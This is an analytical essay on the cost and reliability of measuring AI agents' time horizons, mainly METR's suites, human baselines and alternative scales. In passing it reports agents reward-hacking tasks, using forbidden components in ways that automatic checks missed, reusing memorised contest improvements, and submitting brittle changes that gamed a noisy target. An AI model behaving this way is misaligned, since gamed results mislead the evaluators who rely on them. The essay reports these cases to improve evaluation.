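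The objection about hourly pay is weaker, because the bonuses favour speed. By Witkin's own account, the fastest person on a task that takes four hours on average receives bonuses worth about six hours' pay. Taking an extra hour earns one more hour's pay but puts most of those bonuses at risk. Someone who doesn't expect to be the fastest has less reason to hurry, so the pay scheme may still have lengthened some baselines.

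### How timing errors affect the trend

METR publishes its code and raw data, so outsiders can measure how much these problems matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer, did so in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026. ErnestScribbler observed that METR treats each task's length as exact. But most lengths come from a handful of successful attempts, and some are estimates because nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler carried the resulting uncertainty from the human times through to the horizons and then to the doubling time.

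| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28–47% higher |
| Assume a shared error as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times higher or lower |

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler discloses that AI tools wrote nearly all the code, but the code is public and the results agree with Kwa and colleagues' prediction that leaving out failures would make horizons too low. Based on the re-analysis, correcting for this would raise a two-hour horizon to between 2 hours 34 minutes and 2 hours 56 minutes.

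The 14% increase is small because the intervals are already very wide, mainly because of the limited number of tasks. On the original suite, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An error shared by all the baseliners would matter much more. If they were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, a two-hour horizon could really be 52 minutes or 4 hours 36 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, that factor of 2.3 would move the date when models reach any given horizon about eight months earlier or later.

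ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. This pattern is plausible because METR tried to match people to suitable tasks. It would make the hard tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. Because this error would grow with task length, the doubling time would be wrong too.

Suppose the people who did the longest tasks work twice as fast as those who did the shortest. A measured rise in time horizon from one minute to about 17 hours is ten doublings, but it would have been eleven with equally skilled people throughout. The true doubling time would therefore be only about 9% shorter than the measured one. Kwa likewise argues that even an error that grows with task length changes the long-run doubling time little, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length.

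Recent trends are more vulnerable to error because they cover a much smaller range. If the same twofold error builds up entirely between one hour and 16 hours, five real doublings are measured as four, and the true doubling time over that range is 20% shorter than the measured one. The error could also run in the other direction. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR systematically overestimates or underestimates the lengths of these tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

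## What it costs to time people on multi-day tasks

METR's January 2026 suite (TH1.1) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The original suite had 14 such tasks, six of them timed. Cost is a likely reason so few were timed. At the rate METR advertised in early 2025, one attempt at a five-minute task costs about $8 in wages, and one attempt at a 160-hour task, roughly a working month, costs $16,000.

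### What METR has paid

In *Contractor Software Engineers*, a notice recruiting baseliners, METR offered $100 an hour, or more for very skilled people. Everyone who succeeded also earned a bonus of $50 for each hour that people took on average to finish the task, and the fastest person earned another $100 for each of those hours. On a task that took people 40 hours on average, someone who worked 40 hours would earn $4,000 if they failed and $6,000 if they succeeded, and the fastest person would earn about $10,000. If nobody succeeded, the baseliners shared the bonus, so METR could pay a lot for a task and still have no measured time for it.

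The original study used 2,529 hours of baselines, which would cost about $253,000 at $100 an hour, before bonuses. METR may have paid less, because it had raised its rate shortly before it published the notice. It paid for almost nine hours of work for each of the 286 successes on the longer tasks.

METR also paid outsiders to build tasks. In a guide for task developers, it offered $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task. It had paid out more than $100,000 in these bounties, and it stopped accepting new submissions in November 2024. At $300 an hour, $100,000 buys about 333 hours of tasks, or two tasks that each take a working month. Under the earlier terms in *Bounty* (2024), a written specification earned $200 and a working task earned three times the estimated cost of paying a person to complete it. Tasks that were especially relevant, varied or easy to set up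 earned more.

### A cost model

Some people fail, so a tester has to pay for more attempts than the number of successful timings wanted. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the wages for one task are:

cost = successes wanted × task length × hourly pay / completion rate

Suppose a tester wants three successes, the completion rate (the share of attempts that succeed) is 50%, and pay is $100 an hour. A 40-hour task then takes six attempts, or 240 paid hours, and costs $24,000. A 160-hour task takes 960 hours and costs $96,000. Three tasks of that length would take more hours than all the baselines in the original study combined.

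The 50% completion rate is close to the 51% or 62% that Kwa and colleagues report, but their attempts were much shorter, and the longer attempts often had a lower completion rate. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes eight hours as the effective cut-off for most attempts. We can therefore infer very little from these data about how many people would finish a week's work or a month's.

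The hourly rate may also be too low. METR assumed $150 an hour for expert labour in a later study of AI research costs, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 40-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes, 50% completion, $100 an hour | $24,000 | $96,000 |
| 62% completion | $19,400 | $77,400 |
| 25% completion | $48,000 | $192,000 |
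| $150 an hour | $36,000 | $144,000 |
| Failed attempts stop halfway | $18,000 | $72,000 |

An attempt that fails early costs less than a completed one, but it is less informative. If someone gives up after 20 hours, we learn only that the task would have taken them longer than 20 hours.

The model gives an average, so a tester who pays for exactly six attempts may get fewer than three successes. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, six attempts produce at least three successes only about 66% of the time. Nine attempts raise that to 91%, but they also raise the wages for a 40-hour task to $36,000. The tester could instead run one attempt at a time and stop after the third success, but that would still take six attempts on average, or about six months for a 160-hour task.

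Kwa and colleagues explain that very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because tasks that did would cost more to baseline. Real work is often less forgiving. Making long tasks more realistic would therefore raise the cost of baselining them, since each attempt would take more hours and fewer people would finish.

### Building and testing the tasks

Wages for the timed attempts are only part of the cost. The next table adds METR's advertised bonuses, its bounty for building a task, and the cost of one full trial run like those METR used to confirm that a person could complete each task.

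| Item | 40-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for six attempts | $24,000 | $96,000 |
| Bonuses for three successes | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Building the task | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| One trial run | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The total comes to $1,250 for each hour of task length. It excludes the cost of METR's own staff and of the computing people need for the tasks, which can be substantial in machine learning. One RE-Bench problem, for example, is to write fast code for a graphics processor. The cost of building tasks is also uncertain, because a bounty is what METR was willing to pay, and a month-long task may take much more or much less than four times the effort to build that a week-long one does.

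AI systems do not yet seem able to take over the design work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

A tester could save money by timing one success per task instead of three. The cost would fall to $750 per hour of task length, so a budget for three tasks would cover five. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis gives some support to this, since uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals only slightly. But that suite had more than a hundred tasks. With only ten month-long tasks, one unusually fast or slow baseliner could noticeably change the result.

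### Keeping pace with the horizon

A suite needs tasks about as long as the horizon it measures, so testers have to add longer ones as agents improve. The Indian Express reports that the horizon of recent models has doubled every three to four months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate from METR's November 2026 results, it grows tenfold in a year. The cost of timing people on a fixed number of tasks near the horizon also grows tenfold if their completion rate and hourly pay stay the same.

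The table starts at sixteen hours, the level METR's chart reached in May 2026, and uses the total of $1,250 per hour of task length. It assumes ten tasks with six attempts each.

| | Task length | Cost of ten tasks | Working years of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 hours | $200,000 | 0.5 |
| After one year | 160 hours | $2 million | 5 |
| After two years | 1,600 hours | $20 million | 48 |

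These sums matter a great deal to METR, which The Indian Express describes as a 30-person nonprofit funded mainly by private philanthropies, but they would matter much less to a large AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices. Building and timing a 40-hour task would cost as much as about 21 days of that researcher's use.

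Money cannot remove the delay, however. Someone working full time puts in about 167 hours a month, so a task of more than 600 hours takes one person longer than the 3.6 months in which the horizon doubles. Dividing the task among several people would not help, because task length is the time one person needs.

Testers can allow for this growth by starting with tasks well beyond the current horizon, but only up to a point. Suppose someone starts a task of L hours today and works on it full time. By the time they finish, the horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(L/600). The task is still at least as long as the horizon only if today's horizon is no more than:

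L × 2^(−L/600)

This expression peaks at about 320 hours, when L is about 870 hours. Once the horizon passes 320 hours, or about two working months, it will overtake any new task before a tester finishes timing it. Tasks shorter than 870 hours start too close to the horizon, and longer ones give the horizon more time to grow.

If the horizon starts at sixteen hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach the 320-hour limit in a little under 16 months, around August 2027. If it doubles every seven months instead, the limit would rise to about 620 hours and the horizon would reach it years later. Testers could also start very long timings before the horizon reaches the limit. But they would have to commit to tasks that no current agent could do, and would find out only later whether those tasks distinguish between future models.

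### Finding people and keeping them

METR could time short tasks by hiring people to work in their spare hours. Its recruitment notice described a part-time remote contract and asked people to complete at least 16 hours before the end of January. A single attempt at a 40-hour task takes two and a half times that minimum. Someone working eight hours a week would need 20 weeks to finish a 160-hour task.

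To finish the timing in a month, METR would have to hire people who are between jobs, on leave or able to turn down other clients. These people may be faster or slower than those who did the short tasks, which would distort both the horizons and the doubling time.

Choosing suitable people would also be harder. METR was willing to accept applicants without formal credentials if they did well on a paid assessment task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. An eight-hour assessment is a good test for an eight-hour task, but it is only a twentieth as long as a 160-hour task and cannot show whether someone can plan a month of work or recover from a bad decision made in the first week. Giving ten applicants a 40-hour assessment would cost $40,000 in wages before any timing began.

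People who start a multi-day task may not finish it. Under METR's bonus scheme, the fastest person on a 160-hour task would earn about $24,000 in bonuses, and anyone else who succeeded would earn about $8,000. These bonuses give people who expect to succeed a strong reason to continue, but they are a weak incentive for anyone who is stuck and could earn the same hourly pay on an easier task. Others will fall ill, find a permanent job or lose interest.

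Even a modest dropout rate greatly reduces the number of people who finish a task lasting several months. Suppose one person in ten leaves each week for reasons unrelated to the task, and everyone else eventually succeeds. About 90% would finish a 40-hour task, 66% a 160-hour task and 21% a 600-hour task. Including wages paid to people who leave, each success on the 600-hour task would cost about two and a half times one person's wages for the full task. Costs would therefore grow faster than task length, so the tenfold yearly increase is an optimistic estimate.

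Long tasks are also hard to time accurately. METR let baseliners stop the clock and take breaks whenever they wanted, and expected them to work swiftly the rest of the time. Breaks matter little in a two-hour attempt. But a month-long attempt includes about 20 working days, and people keep thinking about hard problems in the evenings. This unrecorded thinking makes a task look shorter, while the time people spend each morning recalling the previous day's work makes it look longer.

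In the 50 METR recordings they watched, Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic. Checking recordings of long attempts would also take time. Six attempts at a 160-hour task produce 960 hours of video, which would take one reviewer more than two working weeks to watch at ten times normal speed.

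### Whether baseliners may use AI

METR's notice allowed baseliners to use the internet but not large language models. This rule makes task length a clear measure of the time a person needs without AI help, but working without AI has become much less natural for skilled people. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, three times what METR would pay a baseliner for eight hours. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Those researchers are unusually heavy users, but they are also the kind of expert a month-long AI research task would need.

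METR has already had trouble recruiting people to work without AI. *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR study of how much AI speeds up software developers, in which some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. A month-long ban on AI would be a greater burden on participants than an afternoon's ban, and harder to enforce. Those who accepted it might also be unrepresentative, for example because they had never found AI very useful.

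Letting participants use AI would make recruitment easier but would undermine the scale. Suppose a task takes people 160 hours without AI and 80 hours with new tools. Its measured length would halve, even though it would be no easier for an agent working alone. The horizon of an agent that succeeds on half of such tasks would also halve. Testers would have to repeat their timings as the tools improved, or give everyone the same fixed set of tools and keep it available for years.

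It is also unclear which time to count when someone works with agents. In the same progress report, METR notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on task time. If a baseliner starts an agent, does something else for three hours and then checks its work for ten minutes, the task could count as ten minutes or more than three hours.

### Secrecy and faulty tasks

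If a task or its solution gets into a model's training data, the model may solve the task from memory. METR asked its task developers to post no details on the public web and to keep cloud files private. Developers also had to switch off chat history in ChatGPT and avoid other AI assistants unless they could be sure their providers would not train on the data. METR keeps most HCAST tasks unpublished for the same reason.

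Long tasks are harder to keep secret and more expensive to replace if they leak. Six people who each work on a problem for a month will know it in detail, run many internet searches about it and perhaps want to ask someone for help. If they may use AI, they will also send much of the task to an AI company. In the illustration, replacing a leaked 160-hour task costs about $200,000, compared with $10,000 for an eight-hour task.

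Testers can also pay to time a task and later lose it to a fault. When METR revised its original suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, which together made up about a third of the suite. METR says the problems were generally confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring program or tasks that were easy to reward-hack, meaning an agent could pass without doing the work as intended.

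METR revised the human time estimate as well as the definition for only 13 of the 40 tasks it changed. It also removed 15 tasks, so it could no longer use the original times for 28 tasks, or one in six. If month-long tasks fail at the same rate, a tester who needs ten usable ones should build and time twelve, which would add about $400,000 to the cost. The rate could well be higher, because a longer task has more places for a fault.

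Trial runs by people catch some problems early, but people who are trying to do a task properly may never notice a way to cheat its scoring program. Running agents on the task before paying for human timings would expose more of these loopholes, though a more capable later model could still find one that earlier models missed.

### What it costs to run the agents

Once METR has timed people on a task, it can reuse those times for every later model, but it has to test each new model from scratch. It first gives the model tools and tries it on a small set of development tasks, adjusting the setup to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite, about 1,000 runs in all.

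The agent runs should take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs repair, so METR has to restart some. Its staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. They use language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacking in the records, and several people review each suspicious run before METR settles its score. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

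Human review is necessary because automatic checks miss some cheating. In one RE-Bench problem, agents must build a language model without certain standard components. Kwa and colleagues found that agents sometimes used these components indirectly, in ways that a program could not detect. This cheating did not meaningfully affect their results, but each run of a longer task leaves a longer record for people to read.

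METR's account of the process gives no price for a complete evaluation, and METR receives free computing credits from the major AI companies. Long runs can be expensive, however. In METR's study of AI research costs, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and METR allowed each run up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder. Six runs at that limit would cost $60,000 for one task and one model. Testing four models this way would cost $240,000, more than the $200,000 needed to build and time a 160-hour task. Most runs on METR's ordinary suite probably cost far less because the tasks are much shorter.

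Testing agents still takes much less calendar time than timing people, because testers can run many copies of an agent at once. Even so, METR does not have the capacity to evaluate every important release. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had published no horizon.

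## Extending the scale without timing people

Testers who cannot afford to time people on month-long tasks can ask an expert to estimate how long a task takes, infer its length from how models perform on it, or choose software that clearly took people a long time to write. They can also measure tasks in dollars instead of hours, or convert another capability score into a time horizon.

### Asking an expert

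METR already relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks. At the rates in the previous section, estimating the length of a 160-hour task instead of timing six people on it saves about $136,000 in wages and bonuses. The method assumes that someone who reads a task or its solution can predict how long a skilled newcomer would need, including the time lost to wrong turns.

Few checks compare estimated times with measured ones, and those few are small. Kwa and colleagues timed six SWE-bench Verified repairs, and only three fell within the annotators' estimates. The largest error was more than fivefold, partly because the annotators had assumed some knowledge of the code.

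METR (2026) made a less direct check using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR asked two leading contributors how long six of their improvements had taken them. It also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours from the code changes and related discussions. The contributors remembered 142 hours in total, and the model's estimates totaled about 37% less. One contributor recalled spending 40 hours on reading and experiments for a small code change that the model estimated had taken about seven hours.

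METR's instructions warned the model that a short change can take weeks of work. But the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and failed ideas often don't appear in the finished code. An expert who judges a task by its solution faces the same difficulty. The comparison is still weak evidence, because it covers only six improvements and compares a model's guesses with people's memories.

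METR corrected the model's estimates by multiplying them by 1.58, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.62. If every length in a suite were too low by that factor, horizons would be too low by two thirds of a doubling, or about two and a half months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The problem would be worse in a suite with timed short tasks and estimated long ones, because the long tasks would look too short compared with the rest and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do.

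### Inferring length from models' results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate how long tasks take people from which AI models can do them. Unlike METR, they use item-response theory in full, estimating each task's difficulty as well as each model's ability from passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that a model passes a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A task that only the strongest models pass has a high b, and a model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of passing the task.

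The units of b are arbitrary, so Liu and colleagues tie them to human time using METR's original 170 tasks. They fit a straight line:

log h = slope × b + intercept

where h is the human time. On the fitted line, each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder takes people about 11.5 times as long. Once the line is in place, any task with enough model results has an implied length, even if nobody has timed a person on it.

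Liu and colleagues applied the line to four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench), professional office work (GDPval) and computer-security challenges (Cybench). They had results for only 51% of the possible model-task pairs. When they deleted half of those results at random and refitted the statistical model, the ranking of tasks by difficulty hardly changed. The method therefore works well with missing data, but this test doesn't show that its estimates are accurate.

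The line has an R² of 0.81 on METR's own tasks, which Liu and colleagues used to fit it. These tasks cover about seventeen doublings of length, so R² can be high even when the errors are large. If the lengths were spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.81 would mean a typical error of about two doublings, or a factor of four.

The tests on other benchmarks are more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical prediction increased with the annotators' broad time categories. On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the recorded human time, with an R² of 0.45. But the recorded time on Cybench is the first solver's, which is probably faster than typical. Liu and colleagues also left out every Cybench challenge that no model had solved.

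They compared BRIDGE with direct guesses that two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, made from the task descriptions. Both models put the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated their lengths. On SWE-bench Verified, they gave similar guesses for longer and shorter repairs. Opus 4.6 had guessed too low on NanoGPT, so no single correction would fix estimates of this kind.

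In BRIDGE, the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven, and reaches roughly two hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the top-ranked model. That is less than half of METR's figure for the same model on the original suite, but still within METR's wide confidence interval. BRIDGE has results for Claude Opus 4.5 only on SWE-bench Verified, and no model in its data newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet has results on METR's tasks. The newest models' horizons are therefore linked to human completion times only through older models that attempted both sets of tasks.

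Liu and colleagues' trend is only partly independent support for METR's, although they describe it as independent. All the human times on their scale come from METR, and they justify the straight line partly by noting that METR's horizons grow exponentially. Their new evidence is that results from other benchmarks, placed on METR's scale, give a similar growth rate.

### The risk of circularity

If models' results determine a task's length, testers can no longer use that length to compare models with people. Suppose people need 16 hours for a task, but models pass it as often as they pass two-hour tasks. BRIDGE would treat it as a two-hour task, and no model would get credit for 16 hours of work. A puzzle that people solve in five minutes and most models fail would count as a long task, so the first model to solve it would seem to have a longer time horizon.

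Unlike METR's lengths, these implied lengths can also change after they are estimated. If developers train all their new models heavily on one kind of programming, those tasks become easier for models and their implied lengths fall.

BRIDGE's time estimates for GDPval may be too short because of lenient grading. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks to reflect their real work, yet BRIDGE most often estimates that they take about 4 to 15 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro decided which answers passed, without an expert's answer for comparison, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is at best a proxy for expert opinion. A lenient grader would make the tasks look easier, which would lead BRIDGE to estimate shorter times.

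The method is weakest on tasks that every model fails, which are the tasks testers most need it for. The results on such a task fit any sufficiently high difficulty equally well, so testers cannot tell whether it would take a person a week or a year. BRIDGE can give approximate lengths to thousands of tasks that some models already pass, but it cannot measure how much longer the tasks in a new suite are if every model fails them.

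### Rebuilding existing software

Existing programs are a source of very long tasks. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a 2026 benchmark developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild a complete command-line program without access to its source code or the internet. The agent can read the documentation and run the original program as often as it likes. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's exactly on every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of known answers.

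The benchmark has 25 target programs, and testers could add much larger ones. Tom Adamczewski, its main engineer, said in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the same set-up could handle anything from ten-line programs to ones with tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel. The original program also supplies the correct answers, so writing a scorer takes much less work.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours rebuilding gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which technically counts as a failure, but Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

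The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with a score of 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs take weeks to months of human work. The benchmark's developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), found that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%.

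These results do not give a time horizon, because nobody has timed a person on the tasks. Adamczewski said the human times were guesses, and he called his own figure of several weeks for another program, a text converter also of about 16,000 lines, "extremely speculative". The range of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree is 80 to 680 working hours, or about three doublings. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that uncertainty amounts to 11 months of progress. Timing people on some of the smaller programs would show how human time grows with program size, and would cost much less than timing them on the largest.

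Memorization may also have raised the scores, because the targets are mostly open-source programs and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI thinks memorization did not dominate the results but cannot rule out some effect. Agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorized. The tasks are also unusually well specified, because an agent that is unsure what to build can run the original program to check. Few engineers can do that when they write something new.

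### Dollars instead of hours

At $150 an hour, 2 to 17 weeks of an engineer's time would cost between $12,000 and $102,000, against $251 for the agent. In July 2026, METR made such comparisons systematic with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The measure suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster, where each further gain takes roughly predictable effort. METR assumes that agents make quick progress at first and run out of useful ideas sooner than people do.

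METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. The six improvements that METR asked about added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours of work for each 1%. Opus 4.6's estimates for a larger set of improvements, after correction, gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. An agent's expenditure horizon is then the budget x at which:

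agent's speedup in % = x / $2,500

METR started six models from the March 2026 record, which trained the contest's model in 85.56 seconds. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, mostly for experiments. METR chose a late starting point because, in trial runs from an older record, some models had recognized the contest and reused later improvements from their training.

Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, which gave it an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, which gave it a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Spending the full $10,000 on people would have gained about 4%. METR concluded that agents working alone had contributed little compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort behind the whole contest. The Decoder notes that METR tested none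 of the newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest human cost GPT-5.5 overtakes it. METR thinks the ranking of models is more reliable than the amounts. The human cost could easily be wrong by a factor of two. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion, which METR did not count. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours METR counted for each improvement. Measuring the horizon in dollars therefore still requires knowing how long people work.

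The horizons also include improvements that the contest's maintainer would reject. He reviewed the agents' changes, and METR estimates that he would accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some changes as brittle, such as one that stopped training as soon as a noisy measurement reached the target.

This scale also has a limit, even though dollars have no maximum. If an agent gives better value than people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon is undefined. METR suggests that testers could then report the agent's cost for each 1% gained, as they do for people. That number would still distinguish between agents that are better than any person, which a scale in human hours cannot do.

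### Converting a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI explains that the score on its own is an abstract number. But an analyst can fit a line between the ECI score and the logarithm of the METR horizon for models that have both, then use it to estimate the horizon of a model that METR has not tested.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, does this with Anthropic's own version of the index. The author read the scores off a published chart and fitted a line for the 50% horizon, with an R² above 0.99. The line gave 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

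The longest task in METR's January 2026 suite takes 30 hours, and very few take more than 16, so the prediction of 40.3 hours assumes that the line stays straight beyond that range. The author warned readers not to expect METR to confirm the prediction. The high R² is little reassurance, because the index and the horizon both rose steadily over the same period, and any two such series fit a line well.

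The prediction for 80% success was within the range METR can measure, so researchers could check it. The line predicted 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant replied that METR had tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's score was for the version it launched in April. This explanation is plausible, because the UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. If it is right, the conversion has not yet been tested fairly on this model.

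The same post shows how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Anthropic recalculated its index using 11 evaluations instead of 25, the implied horizon of Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours.

The index and the horizon also rise for different reasons. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model raises its ECI by making progress on benchmarks that are difficult for other models, and its time horizon by succeeding more consistently on longer coding tasks. The two have moved together so far, but *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that this agreement may mislead. People design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the faster growth in both measures since 2024 could be an artefact of test design. A converted horizon would inherit any such distortion and add no new evidence about tasks that take people 40 hours.

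## What happens when models reach the longest tasks

METR extended the scale by adding longer tasks. In January 2026 it released a larger suite, TH1.1, with more than twice as many long tasks as the original. Fourteen weeks later, a new model had reached the top of that suite too, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The enlarged suite of January 2026

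TH1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170 in TH1. METR removed 15 of the old tasks and added 73 from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have been timed. Only five tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

The extra tasks made readings more precise at first. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1, while the horizon rose by only 11%.

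METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, partly because some of the others were no longer available. For the trend since 2019, it kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

| Period | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

All these figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer.

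Growth since 2023 looks faster on TH1.1 because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR had also changed the software it uses to run agents, but the differences were fairly small when it tested five models on the old tasks in both systems. It attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since METR had no rigid rule for choosing them.

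Adding longer tasks lets testers measure longer time horizons, but it may also change the measured trend, which is a problem for a scale they hope to extend indefinitely. About a third of the tasks in TH1.1 are new, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter than on TH1, with largely the same models. Chance could explain some of the difference, because the 95% intervals overlap (129 to 211 days on TH1, 107 to 161 on TH1.1). But those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs, so the overlap probably overstates the role of chance. After such a revision, it is hard to tell how much of an apparent acceleration came from the models.

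### Why a reading fails near the top

METR can locate an agent's horizon only if the suite has both shorter tasks that the agent mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. The failures show where the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Without enough failures, curves that cross 50% at very different task lengths fit the results about equally well.

The table gives an agent's chance of passing all five 16-hour tasks in a suite for various true horizons, assuming a slope of 0.6 and independent tasks.

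| True 50% horizon | Chance of passing all five 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3% |
| 64 hours | 27% |
| 256 hours | 65% |
| 1,024 hours | 87% |

Five passes are good evidence that an agent's horizon is above 16 hours. But they are almost as likely if the horizon is 256 hours as if it is 1,024, so they barely distinguish an agent that can do six weeks' work from one that can do six months' work. If an agent passed every task in the suite, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite.

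When METR's suite runs out of hard tasks, the confidence interval widens, but the central estimate can keep rising. Someone who looks only at the central estimate could easily mistake a shortage of hard tasks for a leap in capability. The shortage is easier to see on ordinary benchmarks, where the top models' scores bunch together. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that clearly no longer separates the leading models, which have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

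Readings are also imprecise when the agent does fail some of the longest tasks. Suppose its true success rate on 16-hour tasks is 50%, so its horizon is 16 hours, and the suite has five such tasks. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22

An error of 22 percentage points puts the measured success rate at 28% or 72%. A rate of 28% has log-odds of about −0.96. At a slope of 0.6, this makes the tasks appear 1.6 doublings longer than the horizon, so the estimated horizon is about 5 hours. A rate of 72% gives an estimate of about 49 hours. Both estimates are off by a factor of three, and about a third of the time the error would be larger. With a slope of 0.4, the factor would be about five.

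METR's fit also uses the shorter tasks, which narrows the range considerably. But those tasks can help estimate a 16-hour horizon only if the curve keeps the same shape from minutes to days.

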